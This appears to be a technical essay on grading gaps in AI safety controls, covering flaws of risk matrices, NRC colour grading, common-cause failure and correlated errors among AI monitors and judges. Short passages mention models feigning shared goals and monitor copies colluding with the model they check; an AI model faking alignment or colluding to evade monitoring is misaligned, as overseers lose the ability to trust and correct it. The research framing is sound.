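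Cells in the lowest row or column also can't be red, because they contain hazards with almost no risk. Using the other two conditions as well, Cox proved that all these cells must be green and that no cell in the next row or column can be red. A matrix with three equal rows and columns then has only one possible colouring, with five green cells, three yellow and one red.

A consistent matrix must therefore give its lowest grade to everything in its least likely row, including the worst harms. The military matrix breaks this rule by rating an improbable catastrophe Medium. That may be sensible, because its Catastrophic column has no upper limit, whereas Cox caps consequences at 1.

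The argument about edges applies to any two neighbouring cells with different ratings, so every matrix with more than one rating puts some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. The three conditions prevent these errors between the top and bottom grades, but they can't prevent them between neighbouring grades.

### How a smaller risk gets a higher rating

The simplest matrix has two rows and two columns, with the probability and consequence scales each divided at 0.5. A hazard is low risk if both values are below 0.5, high risk if both are above it, and medium risk otherwise.

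| | Probability | Consequence | Rating | Risk (product) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard A | 0.37 | 0.38 | Low | 0.141 |
| Hazard B | 0.10 | 0.65 | Medium | 0.065 |

Hazard A has more than twice the risk of hazard B but gets the lower rating. This is because B's consequence is above the consequence cut, and the matrix doesn't account for how far B's probability is below the probability cut.

For both hazards, probability and consequence add up to 0.75. Among all hazards with this sum, those rated low have risks between 0.125 and 0.141, and those rated medium have risks below 0.125. The matrix therefore ranks every low hazard in this group wrongly against every medium one, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, where probability falls as consequence rises. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his paper, points out that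 this pattern is quite common, because many situations involve both frequent small harms and rare large ones. Misuse of AI probably has the same pattern, with many petty scams and very few attempts at mass murder.

The matrix does better if probability and consequence are independent and every value is equally likely, because most of its comparisons between different ratings are then correct. But it can guarantee the order of two randomly chosen hazards only when one is rated high and the other low, which happens 12.5% of the time. In another 37.5% of cases, both hazards get the same rating and the matrix doesn't order them. Cox reports that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs, for example less than 10%.

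Range compression is the problem of very different risks getting the same rating. *A Cautionary Note on Qualitative Risk Ranking of Homeland Security Threats* warns that it can hide important information when one risk is orders of magnitude larger than the others, as would often be the case in a list of AI harms.

The military matrix is weakly consistent if graders measure losses in money and use the example probabilities. Every High risk then has an expected loss of at least $10,000, and every Low risk has one below $1,000. Errors remain between other pairs of levels. A 90% chance of losing $90,000 is Medium, with an expected loss of $81,000, but a 0.2% chance of losing $10 million is High, with an expected loss of $20,000. A commander may reasonably prefer this order, since a $10 million loss could end a programme. But the table then builds in a preference for avoiding large losses, and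 its users never have to state or defend how strong that preference is.

Cox also argued that organisations can't allocate money for repairs effectively using these categories. Putting an uncertain harm in a category requires judgement, so two people may give the same risk opposite ratings. He concluded that people should use matrices with caution and carefully explain the judgements embedded in them.

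### Multiplying ranks

Many organisations number their categories from 1 to 5 and multiply the numbers, as Gomez and colleagues may have done to get the scores of 15, 10 and 8 in their sample risk register. These numbers form an ordinal scale, which ranks the categories without measuring the distances between them. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high.

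Suppose gap A scores 3 for likelihood and 3 for harm, and gap B scores 2 and 4. If the scores are multiplied, gap A ranks first, by 9 to 8. If the organisation had labelled its five categories 1, 2, 3, 10 and 100 instead, gap B would rank first, by 20 to 9. Both sets of labels are equally valid on an ordinal scale because they put the categories in the same order.

Reversing the direction of the scale can also change the ranking. The Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) summarised a review of 30 papers that recommended and demonstrated risk matrices. The reviewers found two common practices, scoring greater risks higher and scoring them lower. On a reversed scale, where 1 is worst, gap A still scores 3 × 3 = 9 and gap B scores 4 × 2 = 8. The lower score now indicates the greater risk, so gap B comes first even though neither gap has changed category.

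Failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list the ways a product can fail, has often added a third score for how hard a failure is to detect. Engineers score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to get a risk priority number. A failure that could kill someone, with scores of 10, 2 and 5, gets the same 100 as a nuisance with scores of 4, 5 and 5. The 1,000 possible combinations give only 120 different results, so many combinations tie. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations replaced the risk priority number in their joint handbook with a table that gives priority to severity.

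An AI grader might easily copy this method, because the three scores resemble harm, failure rate and the chance that later controls miss the failure. Multiplying those quantities is valid when they are estimates of actual numbers, but multiplying ranks from 1 to 10 produces an arbitrary order.

### The case for keeping matrices

Defenders of matrices can answer part of Cox's argument by using logarithmic categories. If each category of likelihood and harm covers a factor of ten, a grader can number the categories in order and add the two numbers, because adding logarithms multiplies the original quantities. If the grader chooses the correct categories, the possible errors are known. Two gaps with the same total can differ in expected harm by up to a factor of 100. If their totals differ by one, the gap with the lower total may have the greater expected harm, but by no more than a factor of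 ten. If their totals differ by two or more, the gap with the higher total has the greater expected harm.

Primatech, a process safety firm, argues that designers can avoid reversed rankings by understanding the risk model behind a matrix and carefully mapping the categories to ratings. Careful design does prevent the worst errors, but some remain because neighbouring cells with different ratings still overlap. Uneven categories also weaken Primatech's argument. In the military matrix, most monetary categories cover a factor of ten, but the probability category Remote covers a factor of 1,000 in the example figures.

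Another defence is that matrices are for discussion and screening, and nobody should expect precise rankings from them. An engineer and a manager who put the same hazard in different cells can discuss why they disagree. The military also uses its matrix largely to decide who must accept a risk. Rating a risk one level too high may then do little damage, since a more senior official merely reads an extra report. Rating it too low is worse because the risk may never reach the official who would have refused it.

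In practice, people use matrices for much more. Pickering's *Risk matrices* lists ranking hazards, justifying proposals and showing that a control has worked. The last use is especially risky. Suppose a new control cuts the chance of a catastrophe from 9 in 10,000 to 2 in a million. That is a 450-fold reduction, but the military matrix still rates the risk Serious. A much weaker control that cuts the chance from 11 in 10,000 to 9 in 10,000 would change the rating from High to Serious. People who want credit for reducing risk therefore have an incentive to look for hazards just above a boundary.

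People probably defend risk matrices most often by saying they have no better data. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reports that supporters recommend matrices particularly when there is little or no data. The paper on homeland security describes a similar argument, that qualitative rankings are simpler, more transparent and more likely to be used in a crisis. It rejects relying mainly on these rankings because they can reverse or hide differences in risk.

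A lack of data is a good reason to use wide categories but a weak reason to use a matrix. A grader who calls a harm "Remote" has already made an estimate, and can write it down as "between one in a million and one in 1,000" with no further information. A matrix discards part of that estimate. Official approval doesn't settle whether to use a matrix either. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) discusses a book by the risk analyst Douglas Hubbard, who urged caution about scoring methods and matrices even though many standards endorse both.

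A risk matrix is defensible as a first screen for gaps in AI controls if its categories are logarithmic and each grade is shown with its underlying ranges. It is a poor basis for choosing between two gaps with neighbouring grades.

### Two AI schemes from 2025

The probabilistic risk assessment framework by Wisakanto and colleagues comes with a spreadsheet workbook that uses a matrix of this kind. It has six levels of harm, which the workbook defines by several measures, including these two:

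| Harm level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million |
| 2. Tragic | 20 | $200 million |
| 3. Severe | 700 | $7 billion |
| 4. Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion |
| 5. Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion |
| 6. Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion |

The death thresholds above the first level come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers, starting with 21, 34 and 55, and rounding the results, so the levels get wider as harm increases. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression to reflect how harm from AI can spread through society.

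Most of the nine likelihood levels span a factor of ten, and the highest runs from one in ten to certainty. To choose a level, assessors describe a scenario step by step and estimate the chance of each step given the previous ones. For example, they might put the chance that a model has a dangerous ability at 50%, the chance that someone then misuses it at 2%, and the chance that the misuse succeeds at 3%. Multiplying these gives three in 10,000, which is likelihood level 5. All of these chances refer to a stated period, such as one year or five. The workbook then looks up a risk level from 0 to 9 in its matrix.

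When there are several scenarios for the same part of the system, the workbook reports the highest risk level, so that milder scenarios can't dilute a severe one as they would in an average. It also uses the highest estimate if assessors still disagree after comparing their reasons. However, one scenario at level 8 gives the same headline result as 20, so fixing 19 of the 20 wouldn't change it. A more thorough team is also likely to get a worse result, because each extra scenario can raise the maximum but never lower it. The workbook partly makes up for this with a second table that counts the scenarios in each cell.

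The published scales seem to contain mistakes. The first three harm levels and the fifth imply a value of $10 million per death, but the fourth implies $1 million, so its damage threshold may be missing a zero. The second-lowest likelihood level ends at one in 100 million and the lowest begins at one in a trillion, so a probability of one in a billion has no level. The workbook was an alpha version in its first user tests. Expert reviewers liked how it broke scenarios into steps and recorded uncertainty, and they suggested calibration exercises for assessors before they begin.

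In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) apply similar ideas to AI benchmarks, the standard tests that developers and customers use to compare models. They use a scheme called BenchRisk to consider how a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. They studied 26 benchmarks and found 57 such failure modes and 196 ways to mitigate them.

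Experts give each failure mode a severity between 0 and 1, in four bands adapted from the military standard. A failure above 0.75 is catastrophic, meaning it could immediately and permanently make the benchmark useless. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1.0, and a benchmark gains points when its creators reduce the severity or likelihood. For example, developers who can run a benchmark as often as they like can tune their models to it, a failure with a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces its likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the benchmark gains the difference, 0.56.

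All 26 benchmarks that McGregor and colleagues scored in BenchRisk had significant risk in at least one of five areas. On the rescaled scores, 100 means a benchmark mitigates every known risk. AILuminate, a safety benchmark, had the highest average at 74, and its lowest score in any area was 51. WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, averaged 51 but scored only 4 for longevity, or how well a benchmark stays useful over time. Most benchmarks scored badly for longevity, largely because academic researchers publish their test data so that others can repeat their work. At least one BenchRisk author also worked on AILuminate. The scoring also depends on judgement, and five reviewers of another benchmark agreed only moderately.

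A starting likelihood of 1.0 has the same advantage as the military rule for unfinished software checks, because a benchmark's authors get no credit for a protection until they adopt it. But the final score mainly measures how many protections the authors have adopted, weighted by how useful experts think they are. It is not the probability that the benchmark will mislead someone, because the starting likelihood is an assumption.

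The multiplication has problems too. The severity bands have names such as "critical" and "degraded", and their definitions don't establish that a failure scored 0.8 is twice as bad as one scored 0.4. BenchRisk also multiplies the effects of mitigations, so two that each halve the likelihood reduce it to a quarter. That is right only if the second mitigation works as well on the cases the first one missed as it does on all cases.

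McGregor and colleagues did try to check their longevity ratings against how quickly models improved on seven benchmarks, all at least a year old and with a human baseline. Performance on the private version of ARC-AGI, which had a high longevity rating, rose comparatively little between 2019 and mid-2024, while performance on the others rose faster. They considered the sample far too small to support a conclusion.

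BenchRisk is more useful to a grader of AI controls for finding gaps than for rating them, because its severity scale measures damage to the benchmark rather than the resulting harm. A catastrophic failure might harm nobody if no developer uses the benchmark to make decisions, and a moderate one could let through a serious attack if the benchmark determines a model's safeguards.

### When almost every gap is catastrophic

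Suppose a frontier developer has three gaps. A wrong setting cut its cyber evaluation short, nobody reads alerts at weekends, and staff delete logs before investigators can use them. Each could contribute to an attack that kills someone. The military standard classifies a hazard by what it "could result in", and a single death is enough for the Catastrophic column, so all three belong there, along with almost any other gap at the company.

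The military matrix would then have only three levels, High, Serious and Medium, and the probability estimate alone would determine which one a gap received. That estimate is usually weaker than the severity estimate. Many of the probability estimates would probably fall between one in a million and one in 1,000, and all of those gaps would be graded Serious. The board would get a long list of gaps with the same grade and no indication of which to worry about first.

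Adding more severe columns helps only if graders stop classifying gaps by the worst outcome they can imagine. On the workbook's scale, a determined pessimist could connect all three gaps to a global catastrophe. A better method is to estimate a likelihood for each level of harm, which the workbook allows. Suppose a gap has these chances of leading to harm over five years:

| Harm | Chance | Expected deaths |
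|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1 in 10 | 0.1 |
| 700 deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 0.7 |
| 500 million deaths | 1 in 10 million | 50 |

The last row accounts for almost all the expected deaths, although it has the least evidence behind it. If another grader put the chance in that row at one in a billion, its contribution would fall to 0.5 expected deaths and the middle row would contribute the most. Clean tests are unlikely to settle the disagreement, because both chances are too small for any realistic number of tests to measure. Leaving the row out would be no better, because that assumes the chance is zero.

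Graders can sometimes avoid the problem by comparing gaps that lead to the same catastrophe. The number of deaths is then the same for each gap, so they only have to judge how much each one raises the chance of the attack. The faulty evaluation might have weakened several safeguards, the unread alerts matter only at weekends, and the missing logs matter mainly after an attack. A grader could reasonably rank the evaluation first and the logs last, though the ranking would still depend on the developer's other controls. A matrix cell doesn't show how large the differences are, so the grader would have to calculate how much each gap raises the risk.

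## Grading a gap by the risk it adds

Added risk is the expected harm with a gap minus the expected harm with the control working, when nothing else changes. If a developer expects its model to cause $50 million of damage a year with a working monitor and $53 million with the monitor it actually has, the gap adds $3 million of expected damage a year.

The $53 million total would be a poor basis for the grade because most of it would remain after a repair. A developer whose model could help with a catastrophic attack has a large total risk even when every control works, so grading by the total would give a broken evaluation and a misfiled log the same severe grade. Subtracting the risk that would remain after a repair leaves only the risk that the gap adds. This added risk still depends on how dangerous the activity is, since an unread alert adds more risk when the model is more capable.

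### How nuclear inspectors colour a finding

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects the country's reactors, has graded faults in roughly this way since 2000. Under its current rules, the *Significance Determination Process* (2026), analysts estimate how much a fault raises a reactor's core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents a year that seriously damage the fuel. The size of the increase determines the fault's colour grade.

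| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency, per year | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to 1 in 1 million | Very low |
| White | Above 1 in 1 million, up to 1 in 100,000 | Low |
| Yellow | Above 1 in 100,000, up to 1 in 10,000 | Moderate |
| Red | Above 1 in 10,000 | High |

A second set of cut-offs, ten times lower, applies to accidents that release a large amount of radioactive material early.

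The table needs no severity columns because every finding leads to the same kind of accident, core damage. Core damage comes before any harm to the public, so analysts can grade a fault without predicting deaths. Someone grading gaps in AI controls could choose a similar endpoint, such as a customer obtaining working instructions for a weapon. That would avoid disputes about how many deaths equal $1 billion, but weapons and scams would need different endpoints, and someone would have to decide how their cut-offs compare.

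The NRC separates the operator's failure from the broken equipment. A pump that doesn't run is a degraded condition, and the failure might be that the operator never wrote an adequate maintenance procedure. The colour measures the risk from the conditions the failure caused. If a pump breaks and the operator did nothing wrong, the NRC handles it under other rules and assigns no colour. A gap differs from a software vulnerability in the same way.

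Analysts also count how long the equipment was out of action, including repair time. A fault that lasts a month therefore adds about a twelfth as much risk as one that lasts a year. For AI, analysts would also have to count any time after the repair when the gap could still lead to harm.

### A cracked fuel pipe in South Carolina

The Virgil C. Summer power station has two emergency diesel generators, A and B, for when the outside electricity supply fails. On 2 November 2022, during a 24-hour test run of generator A, staff noticed a small fuel leak. The leak grew, and they stopped the engine after about six hours. A crack had spread 140 degrees around a fuel pipe.

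Fuel pipes or fittings on the two generators had already cracked in 2003, 2014 and 2020. Each time, the operator replaced the broken part and watched for further leaks. In October 2023, an NRC inspection report, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station*, concluded that the operator had enough evidence to recognise a design weakness, the use of threaded joints that maintenance work could damage. The report's finding was that the operator had failed to identify and correct this weakness.

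To estimate the added risk, an analyst had to decide how long generator A had been unreliable. Nobody knew when the crack began, but it probably grew only while the engine vibrated. The analyst went back through the engine's test runs until they added up to 24 hours, the time it must be able to run in an emergency, and got 162 days. Over that period, the fault added 2.92 in 100,000 to the chance of core damage, which made it Yellow.

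Fires accounted for about 96% of the increase. In a typical sequence, a fire cuts off the normal supply and generator B is also unavailable. Staff then fail to connect a line from a nearby hydroelectric station, and after the batteries run down they lose control of a steam-driven cooling pump.

The analyst varied the assumptions in four ways. Doubling the chance that staff would fail to connect the hydroelectric line roughly doubled the added risk, to 5.81 in 100,000. The other three changes gave results between 3.17 and 4.22 in 100,000. All four results were still Yellow.

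In December the NRC lowered the finding to White. Its decision letter, *Virgil C. Summer Nuclear Station* (2023), explains that generator A would have run for about six hours before failing and could have powered another cooling pump in that time. The reactor would have been cooler when the power went out, leaving staff more time to bring in portable backup equipment. The first estimate had given this equipment no credit in the worst sequences, because nobody had yet analysed how much heat the pump would remove.

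The backup equipment was a compensating control, but none of the four variations tested what would happen if it had more time to work. One variation removed the equipment from the calculation, which made little difference because it already had almost no role in the worst sequences. The inspection report did mention that crediting the equipment might lower the estimate. All five results had the same colour, but this was weaker evidence than it appeared because all five left out the same six hours of cooling.

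Since 2023, the NRC has changed its description of Yellow from "substantial" to "moderate" and of White from "low to moderate" to "low". A reader who has the number can still place the first estimate in the Yellow band.

### When nobody can calculate the number

Some findings have no suitable model, or the calculation would take too long. The NRC's *Significance Determination Process Using Qualitative Criteria* then has staff begin with a rough, pessimistic estimate and rule out whatever colours they can. If even this estimate is Green, they stop. Otherwise they consider:

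- how the fault affects the plant's several lines of defence
- how much safety margin remains
- whether the fault affects other equipment
- how badly the equipment or programme has deteriorated
- how long the fault lasted
- what staff could do to recover

Staff can add other considerations that have a clear connection to safety, but should ask whether other decision-makers would reasonably raise the same ones. No formula combines the answers, so staff have to document their reasons. They can't switch to this method just because a calculated colour seems too high or too low.

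An AI grader could use the same first step. For example, if a faulty cyber evaluation has weakened several safeguards, the grader may have enough evidence to rule out the lowest grade but not enough to choose between the two highest.

### Layers of protection

Chemical plants use a simpler method called layer of protection analysis. Engineers estimate how often something goes wrong, then multiply that frequency by each safeguard's probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails when needed.

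Suppose a pump would overfill a tank once every ten years if nothing stopped it. A worker prompted by an alarm fails to stop the pump one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in 100. The expected number of overflows a year is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.0001. If the valve has rusted open and never works, the number rises to 0.01, so the rusted valve adds 0.0099 overflows a year. The likelihood of a gap is also calculated as a product, with four parts.

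*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, treats reliability, independence, response time and robustness as separate properties of a barrier. Independence matters because multiplying barriers' failure rates to get the chance that they all fail is valid only if one barrier's failure doesn't make the next one's more likely.

### A hypothetical AI example

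A hypothetical developer wants to know the chance of one kind of material harm in the year after it releases a model. The harm occurs only if four conditions hold: the model has a dangerous capability, the evaluation misses it, monitoring misses a customer who misuses that capability, and the misuse succeeds. Each number below is the chance that a condition holds given that the earlier ones do.

| | Both controls sound | Evaluation faulty | Evaluation faulty and monitoring built on it |
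|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Evaluation misses it | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Monitoring misses the misuse | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Harm follows | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Chance of harm** | **0.0001** | **0.0005** | **0.0015** |
| **Added risk** | | **0.0004** | **0.0014** |

For simplicity, the example assumes that the developer prevents the harm whenever the evaluation finds the capability.

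In the middle column, a wrong setting makes the evaluation miss half of all dangerous capabilities. In the last column, engineers have also used the evaluation's results to decide what the monitor should look for. The evaluation suggested that the model couldn't write working attack code, so the monitor does little to detect requests for it.

The faulty evaluation accounts for only part of the 0.0014. Even a sound evaluation misses a capability one time in ten, and a monitor built on its results would then check for the wrong things. With a sound evaluation and a dependent monitor, the chance of harm is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.0003. The dependence alone adds 0.0002, and the faulty evaluation alone adds 0.0004. A grader who assessed the two gaps separately and summed the results would report 0.0006, less than half the risk they add when both are present. Financial auditors combine faults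 that affect the same account, and measuring added risk gives graders a numerical reason to do the same for gaps on the same route to harm.

Grading gaps separately can produce even larger errors when two controls are useless without each other, such as an evaluation and the release rule that depends on it. If both are faulty, repairing only one prevents little, so each gap adds almost no risk compared with the company as it stands. Repairing both might still prevent a catastrophe, so the grader has to assess the two gaps together.

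### Compensating controls and shared causes

With no monitoring at all, the faulty evaluation in the example would add 0.002 to the risk. A monitor that misses 20% of misuse reduces this to 0.0004, which is a good reason to give the gap a lower grade. A monitor built on the faulty evaluation's results reduces it only to 0.0012. Auditors already require a compensating control to be precise enough to catch a material error. A grader of AI controls also has to check whether the fault in the first control would weaken the second.

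Engineers call a single event that defeats several safeguards a common cause. Let q_cc be the chance that such an event defeats two safeguards when they are needed, and let q₁ and q₂ be their failure rates when no such event occurs. The chance that both fail is:

> q_cc + (1 − q_cc) × q₁ × q₂

When q₁ and q₂ are small, their product is tiny. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* points out that even a rare common cause can then account for most joint failures.

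The usual way to put a number on this is the beta factor, which the engineer Fleming introduced. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems. Engineers divide each part's failure rate λ into independent failures and common-cause failures that disable the whole group:

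> λ = λ_ind + λ_ccf, and β = λ_ccf / λ

Suppose two similar classifiers each miss 1% of attacks. If they fail independently, one attack in 10,000 gets past both. If β is 0.1, a tenth of each classifier's misses come from a shared weakness, which lets one attack in 1,000 past both. Independent failures let a few more through, so the total is about 11 times what it would be if all failures were independent.

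The idea still helps with evaluations and monitors, even though they aren't similar parts. In the example, let β be the share of the evaluation's misses whose cause also makes the monitor fail every time. The monitor then misses all of those and 20% of the rest, for a total of β + (1 − β) × 0.2. The 0.6 in the last column corresponds to a β of 0.5. With a β of 0.1, the monitor would miss 0.28 and the chance of harm would be 0.0007. With a β of 1, the monitor would catch none of the evaluation's misses and the chance of harm would be 0.0025.

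A single β is less informative when there are three or more safeguards. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares models with the same β for every pair of parts and finds that they can still differ in how failures spread through larger groups. A developer with five overlapping controls therefore can't learn how often all five will fail together from pairs alone.

Safety engineers estimate β with a structured checklist. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) adapts the beta factor to audits of AI agents and grades auditors partly by whether they share an underlying model with the agent they check. An auditor running on the same model gets the lowest rating on this criterion, and a weaker model that the developer trusts gets a higher one. A grader can use this rating to identify an obvious common cause of failure, but still needs failure data to turn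 it into a β.

### Do AI safety measures fail independently?

Using different technologies doesn't guarantee independence. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of radar, which detects objects with radio waves, and lidar, which uses laser light. The software behind both sometimes has trouble telling a stationary object from its background, so both can miss the same parked car. Using different sensors reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it.

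Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asked whether techniques for making AI models safe share weaknesses of this kind. They begin with ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the failures are perfectly correlated, they all fail together 10% of the time, and using ten techniques is no safer than using one.

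Dung and Mai then compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make a technique fail, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' goals. Three of the cheapest techniques train a model on feedback from people, from other AI systems or from a weaker supervisor. Dung and Mai judged all three vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model behaves well in training but generalises dangerously to new situations. The most promising affordable pair, which shared only this weakness, combined human-judged debates between AI systems with direct changes to a model's internal representations.

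Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical, and they call it highly exploratory. A shared weakness on their list doesn't show how often two techniques would fail together. They also left out evaluations and monitoring, which they consider promising additions because both work so differently from the techniques on the list.

Researchers have measured correlation more directly in AI systems that judge other systems' outputs. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, where independence would predict fewer than one. Kohli calculated the number of effectively independent votes from the average correlation between the models' errors, 0.391:

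> 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94% accuracy by majority vote, but the panel reached 72.0%, barely above the best single judge at 71.8%. The judges' errors were so correlated that even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones. Differences in question difficulty explained little of the shortfall.

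In the invented example, sound controls miss 10% and 20% of cases. If their misses were independent, 2% of cases would get past both, but with the same correlation of 0.391, about 6.7% would. A capability evaluation and a misuse monitor may be less correlated than Kohli's judges, which all did the same task, on questions that people themselves dispute.

Buying a monitor from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more strongly correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, which suggests that changing supplier should help. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested how well AI judges predict which of two answers people prefer, and found about as much correlation between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider. Mixing the most advanced models with openly available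 ones gave the most independent information. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so a developer should probably test its own combination.

The problem may get worse as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports the same pattern for more accurate models. Developers are likely to rely on AI monitors most when a model is too capable for people to check, and that may also be when the monitor is most likely to share the model's blind spots.

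A shared model, unlike a shared part, can also fail because its copies collude. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* describes research in which a model monitors the work of another copy of itself, and the checks become less effective if the two collude. Rewording the material before it reaches the monitor, sampling the work again or using a weaker trusted monitor can restore some of the protection.

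None of these studies measured how often a developer's evaluation and its misuse monitor miss the same danger, but their findings make independent failure a poor default assumption. A grader who wants to lower a gap's severity rating because of another control should be able to name the data, model or assumptions the two controls share and explain why a fault in them wouldn't disable both.

### No accepted baseline

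The main objection to grading AI gaps by added risk is that nobody has an accepted model of the risk when the controls work. The analyst in South Carolina had a model of the power station, which put the chance that generator A would fail to keep running at 2.7% before the fault. The model also included separate accident sequences for fires, storms and earthquakes. No AI developer has an equivalent that outsiders accept. The added risk is the difference between the risk with the gap and the risk without it, and that difference seems no easier to know than either risk.

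The baseline can also be manipulated. A nuclear plant's licensed design specifies how its generators should perform. If an AI developer has no misuse monitor, the grader has to decide how good the missing monitor should have been, and assuming a mediocre one would make the gap look small. The grader should therefore state the baseline, such as the detection rate the developer promised or the rate the control achieves after repair.

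Researchers have begun to build quantitative models. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) follows the method in a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). The cybersecurity paper first models attacks without AI, using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics. People and language models then estimate how AI changes the factors that determine the damage, based on AI models' scores on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. A Bayesian network, which links the factors by their probabilities, combines these estimates through repeated sampling to produce a range of possible outcomes. The paper reports the proportional increase in expected harm and examines which factors contribute most to the uncertainty.

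The method's baseline is a world without AI assistance, whereas grading a gap requires a baseline in which the developer's controls work. A grader could adapt the method by running it twice, once with the control working and once with it faulty, and could do the same with the workbook by Wisakanto and colleagues. The inputs would also need frequent updates, because AI capabilities change faster than those of a diesel generator. The paper dates from December 2025, and nine months later OpenAI concluded that Astra could carry out attacks at the company's Critical level.

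Estimates of AI risk can vary widely. The expert panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put the chance of catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities at about 60 to 2,000 times the forecasting tournaments' estimates. The tournaments' stricter definition of catastrophe explains some of the difference, but the NRC's colour boundaries are only a factor of ten apart, so a 2,000-fold difference would cross at least three of them.

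### Ranking gaps when the inputs are uncertain

Defenders of grading by added risk can reply that a grader often needs to know only which of two gaps is worse, and that rough ranges may be enough for that. Comparing two gaps at the company in the invented example can test this claim. The first is the faulty evaluation, which adds 0.0004. In the second, the evaluation is sound, but nobody reads some of the monitor's alerts, so monitoring misses 0.4 of misuse instead of 0.2. This gap adds 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.0001.

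| Change to the example | Evaluation gap adds | Monitoring gap adds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0004 | 0.0001 |
| Chance of a dangerous capability is 0.01 | 0.00004 | 0.00001 |
| Harm follows half the time | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Sound evaluation misses 0.3 | 0.0002 | 0.0003 |
| Faulty evaluation misses only 0.15 | 0.00005 | 0.0001 |

The first two changes don't change the order of the two gaps. Both gaps depend on the same chance of a dangerous capability and the same chance that harm follows, so an error in either number changes both risks by the same factor. Suppose the first chance could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5 and the second from 0.005 to 0.5. The evaluation gap then adds between 0.000004 and 0.02, and the monitoring gap between 0.000001 and 0.005. These ranges overlap, but the evaluation gap always adds four times as much risk. A grader who compared only the ranges would wrongly conclude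 that the order was unknown.

The last two changes reverse the ranking because they concern how well the controls work. If the other numbers stay the same, the monitoring gap becomes the larger one once a sound evaluation misses more than a quarter of dangerous capabilities. Developers can gather evidence about these rates more easily than about the numbers that cancel out, which are the hardest to estimate. They can rerun the evaluation with the right setting on models whose abilities they already know, and stage attacks to see how many the monitor catches.

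Ranking gaps this way works only when they are on the same route to harm. If one gap concerns cyberattacks and the other biological weapons, the chances of a dangerous capability and of harm differ between them and no longer cancel, so a tenfold error in either chance could reverse the order. The grader also can't tell from a ranking whether the worst gap deserves the top grade, since all the gaps on a list could be minor or all could be grave. That requires an absolute estimate, and when the estimate ranges from 0.000004 to 0.02, the most honest approach may be to list the grades that the evidence rules out.

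## How far graders agree

Graders who rank gaps by added risk have to estimate several rates, and two graders with the same evidence may estimate them differently. If they give the same gap different grades, at least one of them is wrong, assuming there is a right answer. Graders who agree can also both be wrong, for example when they overlook the same compensating control and grade the gap too high. To test whether grades are correct, researchers need a reference answer, which for severity is usually just a manual or another expert's opinion.

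### Five measures of agreement

Suppose graders A and B each sort the same 100 gaps into serious and minor.

| | B: serious | B: minor |
|---|---|---|
| **A: serious** | 1 | 4 |
| **A: minor** | 4 | 91 |

Their percentage agreement is 92%. However, each grader called 95 of the gaps minor, and two people who handed out grades at random in those proportions would agree 90.5% of the time (0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05). Cohen's kappa corrects for chance:

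> kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.16. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For three or more ordered grades, researchers often use a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when graders choose nearby grades. Quadratic weights give especially high credit for grades one level apart.

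The intraclass correlation, which is for numerical scores, estimates the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the cases rather than from differences between graders and random error. If serious counts as 1 and minor as 0, the correlation is also about 0.16 for these gaps.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance. Here it is 1 − 0.08/0.095, or about 0.16 again. It can handle several graders and ordered grades. A negative alpha indicates systematic disagreement, according to *CTI-HAL* (2025), a paper about labelling reports of cyberattacks.

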